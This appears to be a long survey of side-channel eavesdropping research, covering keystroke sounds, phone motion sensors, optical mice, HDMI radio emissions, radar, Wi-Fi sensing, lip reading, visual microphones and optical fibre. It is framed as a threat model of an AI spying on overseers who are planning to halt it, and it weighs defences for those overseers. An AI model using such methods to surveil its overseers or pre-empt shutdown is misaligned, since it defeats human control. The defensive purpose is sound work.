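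The video-call result is the most relevant to overseers, because an AI that transcribes a meeting receives the same audio as the human participants. But Okada and colleagues switched off the meeting software's noise suppression, and they acknowledge that strong suppression makes the attack less practical. An AI with access to the microphone itself might get the sound before it is filtered. The contact-microphone results apply less directly, since an AI limited to ordinary office equipment is unlikely to have access to one attached to the desk.

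The system also needed a person to check where the software had cut the recording and to pick out one example of the space bar by ear. In the main tests, it covered only lower-case letters, spaces, commas and full stops. An added version handled capitals and deletions with a score of 0.972 on one text, but numbers remain future work. If someone typed a plan to cut power to server 14 at 09:30, the recovered text would therefore lack the server number and the time.

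### Speech from phones and mice

Speech makes solid objects vibrate, and any sensor that measures small movements may register the vibration, even in a room without microphones. Radar, which uses radio waves, may register it from a distance. Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly showed in *Gyrophone* (2014) that software could recognise some speech from a phone's gyroscope, which measures rotation. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026) concerns a less obvious leak of sound, through the technical data that an Android phone's camera supplies with its images.

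Phone apps usually need the user's permission to use the microphone, but an ordinary app can read the accelerometer, which measures changes in motion, without it. In *From Profiling to Parameterization*, Ji, Wang and Zhang (2026) used the accelerometer to recover speech from the phone's own loudspeaker, which shakes the phone as it plays. They trained a speech recogniser on simulated vibrations of phones built in different ways, instead of recording many real phones. On real phones not used in training, it got 46.3% of words right on average and 67.7% in the best case. Ji and colleagues report that an earlier system, ISpyU, got 5.1% right when it had no readings from the target phone.

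The main obstacle is pitch. A sensor that takes 200 readings a second can directly represent tones only up to half that rate, 100 hertz, which is around the bottom of a deep speaking voice. Higher tones show up as lower ones. For example, a 130-hertz tone produces the same pattern as a 70-hertz tone, so the recogniser cannot tell them apart without other clues. Since version 12, Android has limited apps to 200 readings a second unless they declare a permission, which it grants without asking the user.

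The study covers speech played by the phone, not speech by people near it. If the head of security joins the four people's meeting by speakerphone, an app on that phone might recover part of what the head of security says, but these results don't show that it could recover the four people's replies. Ji and colleagues left out headphones and the earpiece because they expected both to shake the phone much less than the loudspeaker would.

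An optical computer mouse can pick up speech in the room. It tracks its movement by taking thousands of pictures of the desk each second and comparing them, so even a still mouse registers tiny movements when a voice makes the desk vibrate. Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips*, turned those movements back into sound and cleaned it up with filters and a neural network, improving the signal-to-noise ratio by as much as 19 decibels, a factor of about 80. Speech recognition on the cleaned-up audio was roughly 42% to 61% accurate on two standard collections of recorded speech.

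The attack assumes a very sensitive mouse that reports its position 8,000 times a second, a desk no more than 3 centimetres thick, and speech at 60 to 80 decibels, which the researchers take as the range of ordinary office or home conversation. The mouse must also be still or nearly still. Fakih and colleagues call their results an upper bound for idealised conditions and say that ordinary use and uneven surfaces could make the method far less practical.

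Access is less of an obstacle, because ordinary programs can read mouse movements without special permission. An agent running on a desktop computer could therefore meet the third condition for a leak without breaking in. A web page could not, because browsers normally report mouse movements only about 60 times a second.

Phones and mice pick up speech less well than a microphone, which captures the whole range of a voice. They matter only after people have removed or switched off the microphones, when some may believe that nothing in the room can pick up what they say.

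### What the defences achieve

The most detailed measurements are of masking noise. Okada and colleagues played either a steady hiss or babble, a mixture of conversational voices, through a loudspeaker while somebody typed. They set the loudness at the laptop to 40, 50 or 60 decibels, compared with about 35 in their earlier tests. Decibels here are relative to a fixed reference near the quietest sound people can hear. The table shows the scores after 300 keystrokes.

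| Noise at the laptop | Contact microphone, 3 m along the desk | Contact microphone, through a wall | Google Meet call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiss, 40 dB | 0.993 | 0.973 | 0.980 |
| Babble, 40 dB | 0.993 | 0.263 | 0.993 |
| Hiss, 50 dB | 0.993 | 0.277 | 0.990 |
| Babble, 50 dB | 0.963 | 0.182 | 0.980 |
| Hiss, 60 dB | 0.970 | 0.257 | 0.983 |
| Babble, 60 dB | 0.383 | 0.240 | 0.970 |

Hiss had almost no effect except through the wall, where the signal was already weak. Babble at 60 decibels defeated the microphone on the desk. On the video call, babble reduced the score to 0.230 after 200 keystrokes, but the score had recovered by 300, so the noise protected only about the first 40 to 60 words. These figures come from one laptop and one text and could easily differ elsewhere.

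Harrison and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that also found steady noise to be a weak defence. The experimenters mixed white noise (a steady hiss) or fake keystrokes into the audio of a voice call. The fake keystrokes worked better because software has become good at removing white noise. Four people talking would produce babble at about the right level, but the microphone would also record their conversation.

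Distance helps because sound weakens as it spreads, and Okada and colleagues advise keeping microphones away from the keyboard. They did not measure how accuracy falls with distance for airborne sound. Their 3-metre result came from vibrations in the desk, so moving a sensor to the far end of the same desk may not help much. They suggest putting soft mats or pads under the laptop, which should weaken those vibrations, but they did not test this.

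Muting the microphone while typing keeps the other people in a call from hearing the keystrokes, but it keeps an AI from hearing them only if the mute control cuts off the microphone before the AI can read its signal.

Removing devices is more reliable than any of these measures, because sound can't leak without a sensor to pick it up, however clear it is. But it is hard to remove every device. Harrison and colleagues point out that clearing a room of microphones now means removing phones, smartwatches, laptops, webcams and smart speakers. The mouse and motion-sensor experiments add devices that nobody would list as microphones. An offline laptop can stay if the overseers need to type, as long as nothing else in the room can record it and nobody later connects it to a network.

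Writing by hand eliminates the keystrokes and leaves no file for an assistant to index. A pen on paper still makes some sound, and none of these researchers measured how well handwriting works, so its advantage is inferred. For a short plan, though, pen and paper cost almost nothing, and the overseers can carry every copy out of the room.

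## Radio: emissions from screens, and radar that senses speech

If the four people connect their offline laptop to the meeting room's large screen so that everyone can read the halt plan, the video cable gives off a faint radio signal that depends on the picture. A receiver can pick it up without transmitting anything. This passive listening depends on accidental emissions from the equipment, whereas in active sensing a transmitter sends out a radio signal and a receiver picks up the reflection. Radar can use these reflections to sense the tiny movements that speech causes, and the Wi-Fi signals that already fill most offices change when people walk through them.

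### Why a video cable radiates a trace of the picture

A wire gives off radio waves when its voltage changes. The voltage in a video cable changes constantly because the cable sends the colour of every pixel on the screen, row by row, typically 60 times a second.

Digital video cables should cancel most of this radiation. They send each signal on two wires, with voltages *V* + *s*(*t*) and *V* − *s*(*t*), where *V* is constant and *s*(*t*) is the changing signal. A distant receiver picks up their sum, 2*V*, which contains no information. But real pairs of wires don't match perfectly. Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-TEMPEST*, consider a second wire that lags by a tiny delay *d*. The sum is then 2*V* + *s*(*t*) − *s*(*t* − *d*), and the last two terms briefly fail to cancel whenever the signal changes.

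The signal that leaks from an older analogue cable is fairly easy to interpret. The voltage follows the brightness of each pixel, so the received signal is a distorted copy of the picture, and software mainly has to line up the rows.

A digital cable sends numbers instead. HDMI, the most common connection for monitors, turns each 8-bit colour value into a 10-bit pattern chosen to limit voltage changes and balance ones and zeros. Two almost identical shades can have very different patterns, so the strength of the leaked signal no longer follows the brightness. The bits also arrive too quickly for an affordable receiver. Each reading that Fernández and colleagues took blended several tens of bits, so they could not recover the exact sequence and had to estimate which picture most likely produced the readings.

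### From van Eck to Deep-TEMPEST

Wim van Eck published the first unclassified paper on radio emissions from screens in 1985, about the cathode-ray monitors of the time. *Long Range Detection of Emanation from HDMI Cables*, by Bari, Roy Chowdhury and Sen, describes the equipment in his television demonstration as very cheap.

For a while, better displays made eavesdropping harder. A higher resolution means more pixels per second, so an eavesdropper needs a faster receiver and more computing power (Brito, Teodoro and colleagues, 2026, *Do Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks Threaten Electronic Polling Stations?*). Kuhn eavesdropped on flat panels and digital connections in the early 2000s, but others struggled to repeat the work because it required expensive specialised receivers.

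Software-defined radio removed much of that obstacle. It uses general-purpose hardware and leaves most of the processing to an ordinary computer. Researchers also released free programs that turn the readings into pictures, but these suited analogue video and did badly with HDMI. When Fernández and colleagues ran text-recognition software on one program's pictures, the character error rate was 92.2%.

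Their own system uses a neural network that learned to reverse the distortion. They trained and tested it on 3,491 screen images, each paired with the signal it produces. About 1,300 of the signals came from a real cable and the rest from a simulation. The network had an error rate of 35.3% when trained only on real recordings, and 29.8% when trained on simulated signals first and then real ones.

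Fernández and colleagues argue that a human reader could work out most or all of the remaining text from context. That is more plausible for sentences than for a server number or a time, as with text recovered from typing.

The test conditions favoured the eavesdropper. The antenna was "somewhat close to the cable", and the researchers knew the monitor's resolution and had trained the network for it. They were trying to get a better picture from a known leak, and did not measure the method's range. In one example with a different resolution, the error rate rose to 50%. Unfamiliar fonts raised it to 48.7% in simulation, but a little extra training brought it back to 29.8%, so using a monitor or font that the network wasn't trained on offers only temporary protection.

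The researchers also found two ways to defeat their system by changing what the screen shows. Random noise that a user would hardly notice made most of the recovered text illegible. A background that faded from light to dark made the recovery fail completely. They illustrated each defence with a single image. The experiment with fonts suggests that a retrained network might recover more of the text despite the noise.

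### What has followed since 2024

Brito and colleagues tested whether an eavesdropper could learn how people vote on Brazil's electronic voting machines. They imitated the machine's display on a monitor and put a receiver about a metre away, behind a masonry wall. They could read the candidate's number with either an analogue or a digital cable. They got no intelligible picture through more walls or from farther away.

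This one-metre limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because Brito and colleagues used one of the free programs without a neural network like Deep-TEMPEST's. Kuhn picked up emissions from a flat-panel display two offices away in 2002, so a metre is not a general limit. On the other hand, a candidate's number is only a few digits, which are probably much easier to read than a page of text.

Newer connections still leak, though less than older ones. DisplayPort, an alternative to HDMI, scrambles its signal, but *Reflecthernet* (2026) cites work in which DisplayPort still emitted patterns related to what was on the screen. Bari and colleagues describe a laboratory comparison in which researchers one metre away recovered text from both DisplayPort and DVI, an older digital connection. The researchers judged DisplayPort safer.

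Claims of much longer distances often concern tasks easier than reading the screen. From 22.5 metres away, Bari and colleagues could tell with about 95% accuracy whether an HDMI cable was emitting. From 16 metres, they could distinguish a still picture from a video 91.7% of the time. An observer could learn from this that someone is using the screen, but couldn't read it.

### Protecting the screen

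The second of the four conditions for a leak, that a sensor picks up the signal, is the hardest to meet for an AI limited to equipment already in a building. The experiments needed an antenna near the cable and a radio that passes its raw readings to a computer. Phones and Wi-Fi access points contain radios, but their chips normally pass on decoded messages and discard everything else, so an AI that took control of one would probably get no trace of the video signal. A building with a radio laboratory would be an exception.

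Shielded cables help reduce emissions. Bari and colleagues compared three commercial HDMI cables at distances from half a metre to 10.5 metres. The unshielded cable's emissions were clearly the strongest at most distances, and the difference between one layer of shielding and two was trivial. The researchers did not test whether shielding stops anyone from reading the screen.

The video cable deserves more attention than the other cables on the desk. *Keystroke Detection by Exploiting Unintended RF Emission from Repaired USB Keyboards* (2025) compared damaged and repaired USB, power and HDMI cables. The HDMI cables emitted most strongly and were the only ones with detectable emissions when intact.

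Distance also helps, and Brito and colleagues recommend keeping a sensitive display away from walls that adjoin unsupervised spaces. The four people could unplug the large screen and read the plan on the laptop. That shortens the cable but does not eliminate the leak, since *Reflecthernet* lists a type of connection found inside many laptops as a source of emissions. Reading the plan on paper would avoid the video signal entirely.

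### How radar registers a voice

Speech makes the surface of a light object, such as a paper bag, vibrate by around a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). Radar can detect such vibrations from across a room, while a computer mouse has to sit on the vibrating desk.

A radar sends out radio waves and compares them with their reflections. If the reflecting surface moves slightly, the peaks of the returning wave arrive slightly earlier or later, a change called a phase shift. A movement *x* shifts the phase by 360° × 2*x*/λ, where λ is the wavelength and the 2 accounts for the journey there and back. A movement of one micrometre shifts the phase by 0.18 degrees at a wavelength of 4 millimetres, but by only 0.012 degrees at 6 centimetres, a typical wavelength for Wi-Fi. This is why most researchers use millimetre-wave radar for speech. The radar measures the phase thousands of times a second,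 and the resulting curve is a rough copy of the sound wave.

The radar signal is a poor copy of speech because surfaces respond less to high pitches than to low ones. Karani, Chittem and colleagues (2026), in *mmWave Radar Aware Dual-Conditioned GAN for Speech Reconstruction*, found that the reliable part of speech recorded through glass was mostly below 1,000 hertz. The speech had only about 30% to 80% of the power of the noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 to −1 dB). Consonants such as *k*, *p*, *s* and *t* depend on higher pitches, around 2,000 hertz. A neural network therefore has to fill in much of what distinguishes one word from another, and it may produce clear, natural speech containing the wrong words.

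How well radar can recover speech also depends on the source of the sound. According to *RadarVox* (2026), a loudspeaker's moving surface vibrates fairly strongly and steadily. A radar aimed at a person's throat, however, picks up the buzz of the voice before the rest of the vocal tract has shaped it into speech, so the signal lacks some of the detail. *RadarVox* concludes that radar alone is not enough to recover high-fidelity speech.

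### What the speech experiments recovered

*We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the strongest recent result on unrestricted vocabulary. The researchers played sentences from audiobooks through a loudspeaker and aimed a radar at a thin reflective film they had put in the room beforehand, about half a metre from the loudspeaker. With the radar 1.5 metres from the film and nothing in between, the recovered speech scored 0.80 on a 0-to-1 scale of predicted intelligibility. The score was 0.76 through cardboard, 0.69 through glass and 0.64 through acrylic.

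Ordinary speech-recognition software got 69.9% of the words in the recovered speech wrong. After Han and colleagues tuned the software to the radar's output, it got 34.2% wrong, compared with 7.2% for the original recordings. The test sentences were new, but the training had included other recordings of the same speakers. Twenty volunteers rated the sound quality of the recovered speech at 4.14 out of 5 on average, but they did not have to write down the words.

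Han and colleagues say the system works through walls, but they tested it only through glass, acrylic and cardboard. They acknowledge that heavy or absorbent walls may stop it from working.

In *Who Speaks What from Afar*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied conversations around a table, which are closer to the four people's situation. They put a radar outside a soundproof room with a double-glazed window and used three sheets of foil on the table as reflectors. They mainly wanted to tell speakers apart. Each person's voice reaches the objects on a table from a different direction and distance, so it makes them vibrate in a slightly different pattern. With three live volunteers, the system assigned 99% of the speech to the right speaker. It also did well when paper bags and a cardboard box replaced the foil, but that test used a loudspeaker in several positions instead of live volunteers.

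Wang and colleagues tested word recognition separately, using a loudspeaker that played only the digits from zero to nine. The system recognised 85% of them, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers did not report word recognition for the live volunteers. An earlier experiment by another team recognised words from live speech with 91.3% accuracy across 23 volunteers, but its vocabulary was only 57 words.

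Basak and Gowda (2025), in *Wireless-Tap*, aimed a radar at a phone's earpiece speaker. Using a 10,000-word vocabulary, they got 59.25% of words right from 50 centimetres. They give the system's range as 3 metres, but at that distance it got only 2% right.

These teams chose their own rooms, recordings and scoring measures, so their results are hard to compare. *ICASSP 2026 Radar Acoustic Speech Enhancement (RASE) Challenge* (Tan, Reju and colleagues, 2026) describes the first public competition in which every team worked on the same radar recordings. The organisers played speech through a loudspeaker behind glass and tested the entries on speech from a collection they had not announced. The winning team scored 0.248 out of 1 for intelligibility. Han and colleagues scored 0.80, but on a less strict measure, so the gap between the two scores overstates the difference. The rules also banned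 outside data and previously trained models, which a real eavesdropper could use. Even so, the low scores are a good reason not to assume that the best single result could be repeated in a different room.

| Experiment | Source of the sound | Distance and barrier | Vocabulary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Loudspeaker, with a film nearby | 0.5–4.5 m from the film; glass, acrylic and cardboard in separate tests | Unrestricted | 34.2% of words wrong after tuning, with no barrier |
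| Wang and colleagues, identifying words | Loudspeaker, with foil nearby | Short range, indoors | Ten digits | 85% of digits right |
| Wang and colleagues, telling speakers apart | Three live talkers, with foil nearby | About 1 m from the foil, through double glazing | Ten digits | 99% matched to the right speaker |
| Basak and Gowda | Phone earpiece | 0.5–3 m | 10,000 words | 59.25% of words right at 0.5 m, 2% at 3 m |
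| Tan and colleagues | Loudspeaker | Through glass | Unrestricted | Winner's intelligibility score 0.248 out of 1 |

None of these experiments recovered an unrestricted conversation between people talking in a room. The danger is greater for anyone who joins remotely and is heard through a loudspeaker, as it is with phones' motion sensors.

### Protecting speech from radar

For an AI using the equipment in a building, the hardest condition to meet is again that a sensor picks up the signal. Some buildings have suitable radio hardware. New Atlas' *Radar can eavesdrop on your phone just by picking up internal vibrations* notes that millimetre-wave sensors already detect motion in homes and cars. But a motion detector may point the wrong way, and its software may report only whether the room is occupied. The research radars delivered thousands of detailed readings a second, and people had aimed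 them at surfaces chosen to reflect well. With live talkers, recovering the meaning is nearly as hard as picking up the signal.

Meeting in person without a speakerphone is the easiest defence, because it removes the source that radar senses best. If somebody has to join remotely, turning the volume down helps only if the change is large. Han and colleagues found no significant loss of quality in the recovered speech when they reduced the loudspeaker from 75 to 65 decibels, and a clear loss at 55.

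Distance had little effect in their experiment, with quality steady up to 3 metres and only slightly worse at 4.5. Angle mattered more, and quality dropped sharply when the radar was 45 degrees off to one side. Wang and colleagues found a stronger effect of distance, and beyond 2.5 metres some objects no longer vibrated enough for their processing to help. The difference probably comes from the reflecting objects and the room, so overseers can't rely on either figure as a safe distance.

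Walls give better protection than windows. *RadEar* (2026) names heavy signal loss in walls as a main limit of earlier millimetre-wave systems, though its own design uses longer radio waves to get through them. Han and colleagues suggest damping materials on walls and windows, masking noise, and keeping loudspeakers away from surfaces that vibrate easily, but they didn't measure how well any of these work. Clearing paper bags, boxes and foil off the table is free and removes the kinds of reflectors these experiments relied on.

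### Wi-Fi sensing: who is there, not what they say

People absorb and reflect Wi-Fi signals, so the signal reaching a laptop changes when somebody walks past. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, a survey by Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), describes systems that use radio reflections to track people's presence, movement, breathing and heartbeat.

Much of the useful information is easy to obtain because of beamforming, in which an access point aims its signal at each device. To aim well, the access point regularly requests feedback on how its signal is arriving, and each device sends back a compressed description of the radio path between them. These replies are not encrypted, and Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) point out in *BFId* that anyone nearby with ordinary Wi-Fi hardware can record them without the network's password. This was still the case in November 2026, according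 to *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026).

Todt and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested whether the replies could identify people by their walk. They recorded 197 volunteers and had usable replies for 161. Their neural network identified the right person 99.5% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for guessing.

Earlier studies were much smaller. Todt and colleagues list 24 of them, all based on more detailed measurements from inside the Wi-Fi chip. Eighteen involved 20 people or fewer, and only one involved more than 50. In that study, researchers told 100 people apart with 80% accuracy. When Todt and colleagues tried the chip measurements on 170 of their own volunteers, accuracy was 84.3%. The compressed replies worked better despite containing less detail.

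The 99.5% figure has important limits. The network can recognise only people whose walk it has already learned from labelled recordings. Each volunteer took part for up to an hour, and the researchers randomly split the recordings between training and testing, so the network was tested on walks from the same visit it had learned from. The volunteers followed a fixed path and had been asked not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heeled shoes. The experiment doesn't show that the system would recognise them a month later in winter coats.

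Still, overseers should take one of the researchers' scenarios seriously. An eavesdropper can use the network address a phone sends out to label recordings of its owner's walk on ordinary days. If the owner later leaves the phone behind, their walk alone may identify them. Leaving phones outside a meeting keeps their microphones away, but it may not hide who attended.

Recognising a person is much easier than recovering words. In the Karlsruhe experiment, devices sent about ten replies a second, which can capture vibrations only up to 5 hertz. That is enough to follow a person's stride but far too low for speech. Wang and colleagues list Wi-Fi among the signals that other researchers have used to eavesdrop on sound, but the identification results are not evidence that such eavesdropping works.

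Wi-Fi sensing is the radio method best suited to an AI that has only the equipment already in a building. An AI that controls a single laptop might be able to read the sensors. Todt and colleagues cite a finding that over half of Wi-Fi devices in use in 2023 supported the beamforming replies, while fewer than 6% gave access to the chip measurements. The hardest condition for identifying people is the fourth, recovering the meaning, because the AI first needs labelled recordings of each person. It doesn't need those recordings to detect that a room is occupied.

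The 2025 Wi-Fi sensing standard, IEEE 802.11bf, makes sensing an official use of Wi-Fi and could make it more common. Todt and colleagues criticised the plans for the standard because they contained no privacy protections. They wanted safeguards in the standard before the technology spreads, according to New Atlas' *Ordinary Wi-Fi can identify people with nearly 100% accuracy*.

Technical defences are at an early stage. Several teams have added random noise to Wi-Fi signals, which makes sensing much less accurate but is likely to slow the network. Todt and colleagues found that these teams had tested this only on laboratory radios, and they saw no promising defence for everyday use. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes a way to disguise the replies with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. It notes that most existing countermeasures,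 such as smoothing or rounding the measurements, lack one.

For now, overseers can remove Wi-Fi devices from the meeting room and switch off the access points around it. This stops those devices from sending replies, though a neighbour's network may still reach the room. Switching off an access point only during sensitive meetings would also reveal when those meetings take place, so a room that never has Wi-Fi is better.

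## Light: cameras, lip reading, vibrating objects and optical fibre

Even with the Wi-Fi off, a wired video-call camera may still have a view of the table, and a security camera may cover the corridor outside. An AI with access to these cameras gets pictures that need no reconstruction and may show who attended, what somebody wrote on the whiteboard and which papers lay on the table. The pictures may also show what people do. In one published experiment, a robot saw a person press its shutdown button.

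Whether a camera can read writing depends mainly on how many pixels each letter covers. Suppose the picture is 1,920 pixels wide and shows 6 metres of wall, so each pixel covers about 3 millimetres. A 5-centimetre capital on a whiteboard is then 16 pixels high, which is enough to read. A capital in ordinary print is about 3 millimetres high, or one pixel, which can't show a letter's shape. But a sharper camera, a zoom lens or a page held closer would put more pixels on each letter, so small print is weak protection.

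### How well software reads lips

Silent video can also reveal speech, though much less reliably than a microphone. Many sounds look alike on the lips. For example, *p*, *b* and *m* are all made by closing the lips, so "pat", "bat" and "mat" are nearly impossible to tell apart by sight. Lip-reading software has to rely largely on the rest of the sentence to choose between such words.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe FLARE, one of the most accurate recent lip-reading systems, in *Learning Visual Speech Representations via Cross-Modal Distillation and Joint Face-Lip Modeling*. They trained it on almost 5,000 hours of video, and it uses both the whole face and a close-up of the lips. It got 13.2% of words wrong on LRS3, a standard collection of clips from TED talks. On WildVSR, a collection of less familiar clips, it got 34.3% wrong, but it had only the close-ups there.

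Accuracy depends heavily on the video. Versions of Auto-AVSR, an older program that many researchers use for comparison, got 19.1% of words wrong on LRS3 and 38.6% on WildVSR. *Read My Lips* (Razlighi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports an error rate of 49.4% on clips from two other collections, and *The Lipreading Gap* (Jain and Harte, 2026) reports 65% on single words.

Jain and Harte's test on 2,189 English words, each spoken on its own, shows how much the software relies on context. Human volunteers got 83% of the words wrong, a higher error rate than Auto-AVSR's. But a word's frequency in the training data predicted the software's mistakes better than how visible the word was on the speaker's mouth. None of the ten people who saw "gondola" spoken recognised it, and one system that uses a large language model transcribed it as "you are not alone".

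These systems can read words outside a fixed list, but they do best with common ones. Razlighi and colleagues warn that context is an unreliable guide to names, numbers and unexpected expressions. A lip-reading system is therefore most likely to miss the details of a halt plan, as is a system that recovers text from typing.

The software also needs a detailed view of the face. According to Jain and Harte, the standard input is a crop of the face at 96 by 96 pixels and 25 frames a second. In the picture that covers 6 metres of wall, a face 15 centimetres wide standing at the wall would be only about 48 pixels across. Software can enlarge it to 96 pixels, but that doesn't add detail.

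The angle of the face to the camera also affects lip reading. Razlighi and colleagues collected 44 clips with side views, hidden mouths or animated characters, and Auto-AVSR got 91.4% of words wrong from the lips alone. The clips are too few and too mixed to show the effect of angle alone. In *Head-Pose-Aware Visual Speech Recognition with FiLM Modulation*, Teng, Zhang and Saitoh (2026) improved their results by giving the software the direction of the head. On LRS3, this helped most with faces turned far to one side. Their error rate on that collection was still 30.3%, so someone looking away from the camera has some protection, but no angle is known to be safe.

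### When a camera helps a microphone

A camera is more useful to an eavesdropper when some sound is also available. *BUT System Description for CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge* (2026) cites an error rate of 0.9% on the LRS3 dataset for software that uses both video and sound. The angle of the speaker's head also matters less when there is sound. *Assessing True Generalisability of Audio-Visual Speech Recognisers* (2026) found that most such systems did only slightly worse when the head was turned by 60 to 90 degrees, and one system's error rate was about 14% at every angle.

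Playing babble through a loudspeaker protects a conversation less well if a camera can see the speakers' mouths. Razlighi and colleagues covered speech with babble ten times as strong as the voice. A speech recogniser using only the sound got 91.8% of the words wrong. Their system, which combines the sound with lip movements and a language model's predictions, got 40.1% wrong.

Meetings are harder to transcribe than TED talks. *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark* (2025) used recordings of group conversations from a 360-degree camera. A system tuned to these recordings got 49.9% of words wrong, even when it used both sound and lip movements. However, the recordings contained several conversations at once, so a meeting where people take turns should be easier to transcribe.

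### From a vibrating object back to sound

Light can also reveal speech when nobody's mouth is in view. When speech makes an object vibrate, each vibration changes the amount or direction of the light reaching a detector from that object, whether the object reflects the light or emits it. The detector turns those changes into an electrical signal, which software filters and plays back as audio.

The principle is as old as Alexander Graham Bell's photophone, which used light to send speech between two buildings about 200 metres apart, according to Science News Explores' *This microphone picks up sounds by watching them*. A laser microphone uses light to listen to people without their consent. An eavesdropper aims a laser at a window pane, or through the window at an object in the room, and converts the reflection into sound. *Lamphone* (Nassi, Pirutin and colleagues, 2022) describes the device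 as able to recover speech at ordinary loudness. Its drawbacks are that somebody may detect the beam and some countries restrict the sale of the equipment.

The Visual Microphone of Davis and colleagues (2014) did not need a laser. They filmed everyday objects with a high-speed camera and used software to measure movements too small to see. In the test that Nassi and colleagues later repeated, a loudspeaker played six sentences at 95 decibels, 5 centimetres from a bag of crisps, while a camera about 2 metres away took 2,200 pictures a second. In another test, Davis and colleagues filmed a bag through soundproof glass while a person spoke near the bag, and recovered intelligible speech. Soundproof glass may therefore not keep a conversation confidential if a camera can see through it.

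Later work made the processing much faster. *Local Visual Microphones* (Shabani, Samadfam and Sadeghi, 2018) combined the vibrations of different parts of the picture to get clearer sound. Its software processed video in real time at 20,000 frames a second, a rate that still required a very specialised camera.

Lamphone uses a light bulb as the vibrating object. An eavesdropper points a telescope at the bulb, and a sensor on the telescope measures the bulb's brightness. In the first version, from 2020, the bulb hung in an office 25 metres from the telescope. TechSpot reports that the music-recognition app Shazam identified two songs from the recovered sound, and Google's software transcribed part of a speech by Donald Trump. But according to Kaspersky's *Lamphone*, Nassi admitted that the sound in the room was very loud.

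The 2022 version used a desk lamp and a loudspeaker at 75 decibels, which Nassi and colleagues take as typical of a virtual meeting. That is a hundredth of the power of the 95-decibel playback. With loudspeakers a few centimetres away, they found that sound moved a bulb by 17 to 55 micrometres. With the loudspeaker 25 centimetres from the lamp, the telescope recovered one sentence from 35 metres away with an intelligibility score of 0.454, which they call fair. The score fell to 0.362 when the loudspeaker was 50 centimetres from the lamp.

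A "fair" score is weaker evidence than it seems, because a listener could recognise the test sentence, "We will make America great again!", from very little. Nassi and colleagues found that at 10 metres the strong part of the signal ended at around 400 hertz, well below the frequencies that distinguish many consonants. They wanted to show that the method threatens people who work from home, but they tested it with loudspeakers rather than people talking at their desks.

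| Method | Equipment | Source of the sound | Loudness | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser microphone | Laser and receiver | Speech in a room | Ordinary speech | From outside the window |
| Visual Microphone, comparison test | High-speed camera | Loudspeaker 5 cm from a crisp bag | 95 dB | About 2 m |
| Lamphone, 2020 | Telescope and light sensor | Loudspeaker in a room with a hanging bulb | Very loud | 25 m |
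| Lamphone, 2022 | Telescope and light sensor | Loudspeaker 25 cm from a desk lamp | 75 dB | 35 m |

Researchers have since tried event cameras, in which each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes. This lets the camera follow fast movements without recording thousands of full pictures. *Event2Audio* (2025) describes a system that used active sensing to amplify the vibrations of a loudspeaker's surface and recovered speech from them. Without this amplification, an event camera and a high-speed camera both lost most of the detail above about 1,100 hertz. *EvMic* (2025) applied deep learning to event-camera recordings, but trained its system on computer-generated examples because real ones are hard to collect.

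A team at the Beijing Institute of Technology used a detector with a single pixel. *Visual microphone based on computational imaging* (2025) reports that the detector picked up the vibrations of paper cards and leaves without a laser. The card and the leaf were about half a metre from loudspeakers playing spoken numbers and music, according to TechSpot. The Debrief reports that the system recovered sounds below 1,000 hertz accurately and slightly distorted higher ones. Single-pixel detection is cheap and produces little data, so it could run continuously, but it requires purpose-built equipment aimed at a chosen object.

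### Telecom fibre as a microphone

Many buildings get their internet through optical fibre, a thin strand of glass that carries data as light. Fibre can also be used to sense vibration. In distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument sends laser light down the fibre and measures the faint reflections from tiny flaws in the glass. A vibration stretches the fibre and shifts the phase of the reflected light, much as a moving surface shifts the phase of reflected radar waves. Researchers use this method to detect earthquakes, whales and traffic.

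A straight fibre-optic cable picks up speech poorly. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding an Ear in Plain Sight*, taped 4 metres of ordinary telecom fibre along the bottom of a wall, played sound at 80 decibels from a loudspeaker about a metre away, and recovered none of it. The fibre did register all twelve footsteps, because they shook the floor and the wall as well as the air. A fibre that can't pick up a discussion may therefore still reveal that people have walked into the room.

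For speech recovery, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an eavesdropper had access to both ends of the fibre. The eavesdropper connects the sensing instrument at the far end and hides a device in the room, disguised as an ordinary cable box, that makes the fibre more sensitive to sound. Using this device, the researchers captured more than 80% of the information in recorded speech from within 2 metres. With three such devices in a room of 27 square metres, they could locate a sound to within 0.77 metres on average.

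Someone who can plant that device could plant a microphone instead. Zhang and colleagues reply that the fibre needs no electricity in the room and gives off no radio waves, so a search for hidden microphones could miss it. Kaspersky's *Eavesdropping via fiber-optic cables* (2026) grants that advantage but concludes that attackers still can't listen to just any room with fibre. It adds that the fibre often ends in a utility cupboard, and ordinary network cables or Wi-Fi carry the data from there to the offices.

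A second team recovered speech without a purpose-built device in the room, but only from coiled cable. Smith, Lythgoe and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Concerns of DAS*, used fibre already in place for a geophysical survey and transcribed the speech with neural networks. Slashdot's *Fiber Optic Cables Can Eavesdrop On Nearby Conversations* quotes a report in *Science* that describes the conditions. The sound came from a loudspeaker up to 5 metres from an exposed coil. Twenty centimetres of soil was enough to muddy the speech, and straight cables recorded it badly even right beside the loudspeaker.

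According to Slashdot, Smith told *Science* that almost any use of such fibre could threaten privacy. The results support a narrower worry about coils, which are common because installers often leave spare cable looped near where it enters a home or office. Zhang and colleagues recommend avoiding excess length and loops, which is easy to check in a meeting room.

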